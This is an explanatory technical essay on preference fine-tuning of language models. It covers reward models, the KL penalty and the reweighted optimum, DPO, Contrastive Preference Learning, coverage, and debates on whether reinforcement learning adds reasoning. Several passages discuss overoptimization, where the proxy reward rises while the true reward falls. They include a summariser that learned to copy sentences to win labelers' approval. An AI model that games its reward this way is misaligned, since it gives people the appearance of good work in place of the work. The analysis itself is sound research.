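# How preference fine-tuning with a KL penalty depends on a model pretrained to imitate humans

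## The basic parts: pretrained model, reward model and KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward behaviour that people prefer when nobody can write down a formula for that behaviour. People compare examples of what the system does, a separate neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to score well by that network's predictions. The best-known use is in chatbots. Developers start from a language model that has already learned to imitate human writing, and they have usually subtracted a penalty from the score when training moves the model far from its starting behaviour. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

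The method therefore uses two sources of human data, the text that the model learns to imitate and the comparisons. Some AI systems have only one of these sources, or neither. For example, a robot controller that learns to walk by trial and error has no human behaviour to imitate at the start. Whether learned rewards could shape such systems depends on what each part of the method contributes.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

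Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts, such as the robot controller) repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, defines the situation as everything the agent has observed and done so far. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent did. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode, which is one complete run, such as a single game of chess.

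These terms apply to a language model with little change. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The model usually receives one reward for the whole response. This environment is unusually easy because the effect of each action is already known. A robot controller, by contrast, has to learn how its motors affect the world, or its designers have to build that knowledge in. Conversation is harder than a single reply because what comes next depends on the user.

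### How pretraining produces a policy

Pretraining shows a network a very large amount of text and trains it to predict each token from the ones before. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the next token is "mat" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people wrote each continuation. A well-trained network therefore generates text that resembles human writing. It is also already a policy, since it gives a probability for every action in every situation.

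A human-imitation prior is a policy trained to predict what humans write or do, and then used as the starting point for further training. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats the pretrained model as a prior belief and human preferences as the evidence that updates it. He also points out that internet text contains insults, falsehoods and private information, and that the training objective rewards a model for reproducing those too.

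### From demonstrations to a reward model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, through a sequence of stages that became standard.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Scale in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Internet text | A model that continues text as people would | Up to 175 billion parameters |
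| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, with answers that labelers wrote | A model that answers in the labelers' manner | About 13,000 prompts |
| Comparison | Several model responses to the same prompt | Labelers' rankings of them | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 responses each |
| Reward model training | The rankings and a copy of the supervised model | A network that scores any response to any prompt | 6 billion parameters |
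| Reinforcement learning | Prompts without labels, the supervised model and the reward model | The final policy | 31,000 prompts |

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text, so the model still imitates people, now about 40 hired contractors instead of the internet at large. Comparing responses requires less of people than writing them, since they only need to recognise a good answer. Leike and colleagues base their case for reward models on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Rankings are also an efficient way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

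A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to score behaviour. To make theirs, Ouyang and colleagues took the supervised model, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

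Here r(A) is the score of response A, and exp(x) is e to the power x. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

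The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted other labelers' choices about 70% of the time. The score is therefore a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designers want. The two can differ even when the reward model predicts labelers well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and it learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time. The researchers wanted good summaries, but they suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

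### The objective and the KL penalty

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π stands for the policy in training, and π_ref for the reference policy, the fixed policy from which the penalty measures distance. InstructGPT's reference was the supervised model. The coefficient β sets the price of distance. The KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, averaged over what the policy in training does:

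KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, yes and no. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, where nats are the units for natural logarithms. The divergence between identical policies is 0 nats. It also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them here gives 0.511 nats. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, the penalty is steepest when the policy favors responses that the reference almost never gives. If the policy always answered yes, the divergence in this example would be ln 2 = 0.69 nats. It would be 6.9 nats if the reference gave yes a probability of one in a thousand, and infinite if the reference gave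 it a probability of zero.

Now let yes earn a reward of 1 and no a reward of 0, with β at 0.5. The reference policy itself scores 0.5. A policy that always says yes earns the full reward and pays 0.35, which leaves 0.65. The 90/10 policy earns 0.9, pays 0.18 and comes out ahead at 0.72. The penalty thus stops training short of certainty. (The best policy has an exact formula, on which a later method, direct preference optimization, relies.)

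Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end with quite different KL divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target KL. For 24-token continuations, the target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerfulness. A target of 10 nats is fairly loose, since it allows the policy to draw all its responses from a set that the reference would produce only about once in 22,000 tries.

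They used the penalty to preserve variety in the responses and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, where its scores are most reliable. Ouyang and colleagues similarly used it to limit overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. In the style experiments, labelers judged only style, so the reward did not cover whether the text was coherent and on topic. The penalty was meant to preserve those qualities by keeping the policy close to the language model.

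### How the two lines of work met

Learned rewards and KL penalties have separate origins. Researchers had been training agents from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks by asking people to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their agents had no pretrained policy. Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal covered reinforcement learning agents in general and did not assume a pretrained policy either. It separated learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's role, from learning how to achieve it.

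The KL penalty came to language models from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) drew on an older branch of control theory that penalises departures from a given policy. They trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Training started from the pretrained network's weights and used a frozen copy of the network as the reference policy. The reward came from hand-written rules of music theory, such as staying in key, rather than from human preferences. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing.

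One of their comparison runs started from the same pretrained weights but trained on the music rules alone, without the frozen copy as an anchor, so it shows the effect of the starting point by itself. By the end, the frozen network gave this run's notes a typical probability of about 0.026, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The trained network had lost most of what it had learned from real songs about which note comes next. A large language model might keep more, because this network had only one layer of 100 units and was trained against crude rules for three million steps.

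Ziegler and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2019. They started with GPT-2, a pretrained language model, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and used the KL penalty from Jaques's work to keep the policy close to the original model. When the reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. InstructGPT then extended the approach from a few narrow tasks to general instructions, and labelers preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

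Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training (the stages after pretraining) that many recipes for reasoning and tool use have since dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, says the penalty was removed from reasoning training to speed up improvement. Rewards at that stage mark answers as right or wrong, and Lambert considers such verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Learned reward models are still used where quality is a matter of judgment. GLM-5's developers combine them with fixed rules in a later, general stage, and the open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage that uses a publicly available reward model. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, but all these models still start from pretraining. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions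 close to the starting policy even without a penalty.

### What is left without the pretrained model

In the standard method, the pretrained model is both the starting point for training and the reference for the KL penalty. It often supplies the reward model's initial weights as well. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on the language model because scoring text requires understanding it. Clay and colleagues stress the value of the starting point, since reinforcement learning on a language model does not have to discover good behaviour from nothing. An agent that starts from random weights has to discover it from its own experience. Its first episodes are close to random motion, and people would have to begin by comparing those.

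Designers could still add a KL penalty without a model pretrained to imitate humans. Jaques and colleagues describe earlier methods that measured distance from a uniformly random policy, or from the policy of the previous training round. The penalty is calculated the same way, but a random policy contains no information about how people behave, so staying near it cannot keep behaviour human-like.

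How much human information remains depends on where the designers put it. A game-playing agent may use no human data at all, with random initial weights and a reward that comes from the rules of the game. In another design, the human data goes only into a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next given an action. An agent could plan with a world model that had learned from recordings of people at work, and it would then predict people accurately without any tendency to act like them. Human data can also enter only through the reward, as it did for the agents of Christiano and colleagues. The policy then starts with nothing learned from human behaviour, and all the information about what people want has to come from the reward model, whether that model learns from the comparisons alone or is itself a large pretrained network.

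## Why the optimum is a reweighted version of the reference policy

The RLHF objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the expected reward. Exactly one policy maximises it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response to a given prompt, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. The best policy therefore depends on the reference policy, whether or not the reference policy resembles a human.

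### Deriving the formula

The result is older than language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation. Writing the KL divergence as an average turns the objective into

average of [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] over responses y drawn from π

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can also move inside the logarithm. The quantity to minimise is then

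average of ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all possible responses. Dividing the denominator by Z gives π*, and the quantity becomes

KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z

Z depends on the reference policy and the rewards but not on π, so training can only change the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The minimum is therefore at π = π*.

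In the earlier yes/no example, r(yes)/β was 2, so the formula gives yes a probability of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. This is close to the 90/10 policy that did well in that example.

The proof allows π to be any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and training may stop before reaching it.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The last three columns give the optimal policy under different settings.

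| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, uniform reference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.299 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.001 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With β at 1, the three products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, 0.299 × 2.72 = 0.813 and 0.001 × 148.4 = 0.148. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.661, gives the column for β = 1.

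Z cancels when one response is compared with another:

π*(C)/π*(A) = π_ref(C)/π_ref(A) × exp((r(C) − r(A))/β)

C starts out 700 times less likely than A, so it needs a reward advantage of β × ln 700 = 6.55β to become as likely as A. Its advantage is 5, which is too little at β = 1 and more than enough at β = 0.5. A response a billion times less likely than A would need an advantage of 20.7β.

With a uniform reference, the reward alone determines the order of the responses, and C gets 98% of the probability at β = 1. The original reference limits C to 9%. This helps if the reward model gave C a 5 by mistake, but it also keeps C's probability low if the score is correct, because the formula can't distinguish a rare good response from a rare error.

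If the reference gave C a probability of exactly zero, C would stay at zero for every finite reward and every positive β, since zero times anything is zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, so true zeros are uncommon. But C must also be sampled before training can reinforce it, and a policy that starts at the reference would at first produce C about once in 1,000 samples. If C's probability were one in a billion, most runs would never sample it. Coverage, the probability the reference already gives to the behaviour that training is meant to produce, therefore affects both the optimum and the chance of reaching it.

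### The Bayesian reading

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the match is exact, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the strength of the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

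To turn rewards into probabilities, they assume that no reward is above zero and treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that response y is acceptable. For example, r(y) could be the log-probability that a sentence is inoffensive. With β at 1, the optimum is then the distribution of the model's sentences given that they are inoffensive. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a constant from every reward can satisfy the assumption without changing the optimum, because it rescales all the factors equally and Z cancels the rescaling.

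On this reading, β also sets how heavily the evidence counts. Halving β squares the factor exp(r), which is equivalent to updating twice on the same evidence. That is how C went from 9% to 88% in the example. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not allow counting evidence twice, so β has to be chosen on other grounds. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

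The view does explain why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that collapse would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, so it is a separate problem from overoptimization.

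They go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the KL term had produced repetitive, less fluent text in several tasks, while a method that matched a target distribution without reinforcement learning gave results comparable to RLHF. Korbak later showed that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. The more recent reasoning recipes work well without the penalty, which weakens the empirical part of this argument but doesn't affect the mathematical result that the unpenalised optimum collapses.

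### How far a KL budget can raise a rare event

Designers can also limit the KL divergence directly by setting a KL budget, which is the total divergence allowed over a whole episode. The budget limits every policy that stays within it, whatever the reward or training method.

Take any event, such as an agent deleting a user's files. Let q be its probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the new one. Sorting all episodes into two groups, those with the event and those without, discards information and can only lower the KL divergence. This rule is the data-processing inequality, and it gives

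KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side equals p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − H, where H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The middle term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. H is at most ln 2, its value when p is one half. Rearranging what is left gives the bound:

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

For an event with a reference probability q of one in a billion, ln(1/q) is 20.7. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the policy can raise that probability to at most 1.69/20.7, or about 8%. With 10 nats, the limit is about 52%. Solving the original inequality numerically gives 6% and 52%, so the simplification loses little accuracy. With 20.7 nats, the policy could make the event certain.

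The bound is much weaker for moderately rare events. If q is one in a thousand, a divergence of 1 nat allows a probability of up to 25%, and above about 6.2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. Divergence also adds up quickly over long episodes, since an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound applies equally to harmful and useful events. Also, q is the reference network's probability, which may differ from how often people would do the same.

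### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no further training of the policy, and there is a simple formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy.

Rank each response by u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. If no responses tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1) instead, so the divergence is

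KL = average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.86 nats for n = 128. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. When responses can tie, the formula overstates the divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is always an upper bound. In the example with three responses, the best of 4 is A 24% of the time, B 76% and C 0.4%, so the actual divergence is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

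Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With 60,000 samples, a one-in-a-billion response reaches a probability of at most 0.006%, but another policy with the same KL divergence from the reference, 10 nats, could give it 52%. KL divergence is an average over all of a policy's responses, so on its own it does not determine how much more likely any single response has become.

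The KL divergence depends on its direction here too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the divergence of the reference policy from best-of-n. At n = 128 the bound is 122 nats. It is this large because best-of-n almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference policy often produces.

### Direct preference optimization

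The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Given a reference policy and an optimal policy, it recovers the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model of preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z, and it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

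−ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At the start, the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the predicted chance that people prefer w is 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. With β at 0.1, the default in the paper, the predicted chance rises only to 53%. To predict 73%, training must make w about 22,000 times more likely relative to l than it was under the reference.

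DPO removes the reward model but keeps the reference policy. Each comparison requires four probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference for each response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in these reference terms. A language model can supply these probabilities, but a human demonstrator can't, so developers would first have to train a network to imitate the demonstrator. When Rafailov and colleagues had no supervised model to use as the reference, they fine-tuned a language model on the preferred responses and used that instead. The theory also assumes that the reference gives every response a probability above zero.

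"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO earned more reward than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF usually uses, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so a standard algorithm can stop well short of it. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters.

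### Why the cancellation fails when outcomes are random

The derivation so far treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it token by token. They use the value V*(s), which is the future reward, net of KL penalties, that the optimal policy can expect from situation s. For text, every step satisfies

β ln(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(next situation) − V*(s)

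When we add up the steps of a response, the intermediate values cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value at the end is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus V*(prompt). V*(prompt) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the comparison, just as β ln Z did.

This works because each token has a fixed effect. In a physical environment, one action can have several outcomes, so the equation contains the average of V* over the possible next situations, while the recorded episode contains only the situation that occurred. The values no longer cancel in pairs, and the difference between that average and the actual next value stays in the sum.

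Suppose a robot jumps a gap. Half the time it lands and earns a reward of 2, and otherwise it falls and earns 0. Two recordings show the same jump from the same spot, but the robot lands in one and falls in the other. Every action has the same probability in both recordings, so DPO's formula predicts that people will split 50/50 between them. The Bradley–Terry model with the actual rewards predicts that 88% will prefer the landing. No policy could make DPO's formula fit those preferences, because the environment, not the robot's actions, caused the difference.

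Even without randomness, two short clips like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments can begin in different situations and stop in the middle of a task, so the values at their start and end do not cancel.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) solves this by assuming that people judge clips by how good the decisions were, not by how much reward the clips contain. It measures a decision by its advantage, which is how the action's expected result compares with that of the optimal policy in the same situation. Suppose a robot earns a reward only at its goal, and two clips end before it gets there. Both contain zero reward, but people would probably prefer the clip in which the robot moves toward the goal, and the actions in that clip have higher advantages.

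Hejna and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, weighted by a coefficient α. With a finite set of actions, this is equivalent to using a uniformly random reference policy. The advantage of an action is then exactly α ln π*(a|s), so the policy can predict preferences directly. Leaving out the discount on later steps, the model is

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(α × sum of ln π(a|s) over clip 1 − α × sum of ln π(a|s) over clip 2)

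There are no values left to cancel, so the method works with random transitions and with clips that start in different places. It needs no reward model and no human-like reference. A version with a reference policy replaces ln π with ln(π/π_ref), and DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action from the same situation. However, the method makes a stronger assumption about people. In the jumping example, the model also predicts a 50/50 split, which is right only if people ignore luck.

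Without an informative reference policy, many different policies can fit the same comparisons. Suppose a situation has three possible actions, and people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy that gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Hejna and colleagues therefore changed the loss to favour actions that appear in the dataset. This partly substitutes for a reference policy by keeping the learned policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

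They tested Contrastive Preference Learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from partly trained controllers. The baseline first learned a reward function, then applied reinforcement learning to the recordings. With one comparison for every two clips, Contrastive Preference Learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received positions and other state readings. When the policy received images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained 1.6 times faster with under a quarter of the parameters. Most runs first trained the policy to imitate the recordings, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

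The researchers calculated these synthetic labels from the advantages of a fully trained controller, so the labels matched the method's assumption about preferences. With labels from real people, the results were mixed. The method scored 109 against the reward-learning method's 89 on a simulated hopping task, but 48 against 72 on a walking task. The researchers suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules that did not fit the advantage model.

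### The objection that a KL penalty is too weak

DPO and similar offline methods train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, with no new labels as its behaviour changes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL penalty is not enough to prevent overoptimization in this setting.

They illustrate the problem with a small example. Suppose there are ten comparisons and four possible responses:

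| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 12% chance that neither X nor Y appears in any of the comparisons. The data then fit both reward functions equally well, and training may settle on the mistaken one. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward gives Y 94% of the time and the safe response 6% of the time. Its true reward is about 0.03, although always giving the safe response would yield 0.5. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 2.6 nats. Raising β to 0.5 increases the true reward to about 0.33, but the policy gives the useless response 18% of the time. A larger β avoids the worst outcome in this example, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no value of β works well.

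The weakness arises because the KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum under this penalty can multiply a response's probability by about exp(R/β), which is 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. This lowers the largest possible multiple to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11. With the combined penalty and the same β, the policy in the example gives the safe response a probability of 72% and Y 26%, for a true reward of 0.36.

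There is also a statistical reason for using the ratio. The comparisons come from the reference policy, so a reward model can be accurate on average over them and still be badly wrong about a rare response. A policy that favours such a response magnifies the error in proportion to the ratio. The chi-squared divergence limits the average error much better than the KL divergence does. The change to DPO is one line of code, which replaces ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) and caps extreme values.

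Unlike DPO, the resulting method is guaranteed to come close to the true reward of any benchmark policy once the number of comparisons is large relative to the benchmark's average probability ratio to the reference. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The best β depends on quantities that developers do not know in advance. The objection applies mainly to fixed datasets, since fresh labels on the policy's new behaviour can correct the reward.

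Even this guarantee depends on coverage. In the example, the policy that always gives the safe response has an average ratio of 2, so relatively few comparisons are enough to learn a policy that does about as well. The policy that always gives X, the best response, has an average ratio of 20, and ten comparisons are too few to learn that X is better than Y.

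## How much of the final behaviour comes from the pretrained model

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so its results depend heavily on how well the reference policy covers good responses. Researchers disagree about whether this coverage also sets an upper limit on what training can achieve.

### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response:

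C_cov = maximum of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y

Here π* is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and a low coefficient means good coverage. In the earlier example with three responses and β at 0.5, the optimum raised the probability of the best response from 0.1% to 88%, so the coefficient is about 880. This is roughly the number of draws from the reference policy needed to get a high-scoring response. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the coefficient is at most exp(Rmax/β).

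Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: the reward labels that a learner requests, and the responses that it samples from the model. They study linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β)

The features φ(x,y) are d numbers that describe a response, θ is a list of d weights to learn, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. A language model fits this form if training changes only its last layer. The learner starts without the features and must get them by querying a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one sampled response with its features.

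An algorithm can learn from few labels even when coverage is poor, because all responses share the same d weights and a label on one response also gives information about others. XPO, an earlier algorithm, needs about d²/ε² labels to come within ε of the optimum regardless of coverage, but it has to seek out informative responses. Online DPO, which labels samples from its current policy, can need labels in proportion to the smaller of C_cov and exp(Rmax/β).

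Computation is different. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in this setting needs a number of samples of at least roughly

the smaller of C_cov and exp(Rmax/β)

The exact theorem sets Rmax to 1, and its second term is exp(1/(2β)). It assumes at least 1/β³ features and a learner that labels less than an eighth of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. The learner can either guess weights that would make this response likely, which takes exponentially many guesses in d, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears. The exp(1/(2β)) term covers large β, where even the optimal policy stays close to the reference and a rare response gains little probability.

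The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of sampled responses and the number of labels near these limits. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy but requests a label only when a pair's features differ in a way not already represented among the labelled pairs. When the reference policy has poor coverage, the algorithm therefore needs more samples but not more labels.

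If a pretrained model gives a good answer once in a million samples, finding one takes a lot of sampling but is possible. If the policy instead chose uniformly among 50,000 tokens at each step, and the only good response were one specific string of 20 tokens, the probability of sampling it would be one in 50,000²⁰, or about one in 10⁹⁴. A billion samples per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10²⁶, so they would almost certainly not include it.

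If the learner could get feedback on partial responses, checking each token as it went, it would need at most 20 × 50,000, or one million, guesses. Foster and colleagues prove a related result that depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. It requires that the same kind of linear model can also represent the optimal choice of each next token.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

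Most experiments on this question use verifiable rewards on mathematics or programming problems. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response fails, the scores are equal and the prompt provides no signal. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a correct response. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this lack of signal as the reason standard training stalls, since it affects the problems that most require new reasoning.

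Researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises only pass@1, it could mean the model now produces solutions more often that it could already produce before. A rise at large k suggests the model can now solve problems that were practically out of reach.

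Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when allowed many. In one run on competition mathematics, 450 training steps raised the share of held-out problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the original model solved 23, including all 19 that a trained model solved.

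Lucky guesses explain little of the original model's success. Yue and colleagues read its answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that the training selects reasoning the model already has. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

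These results come from the training recipes of early 2025. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the objection that such runs often stop after a few hundred steps, too early to find new kinds of reasoning. For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems from five domains. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. The related ProRL paper (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) replies more directly to Yue and colleagues, reporting that after prolonged training the model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

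Later work has tried to establish when each result occurs. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both types. Some models first practised only the separate operations, while others also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions.

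| Model and earlier training | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
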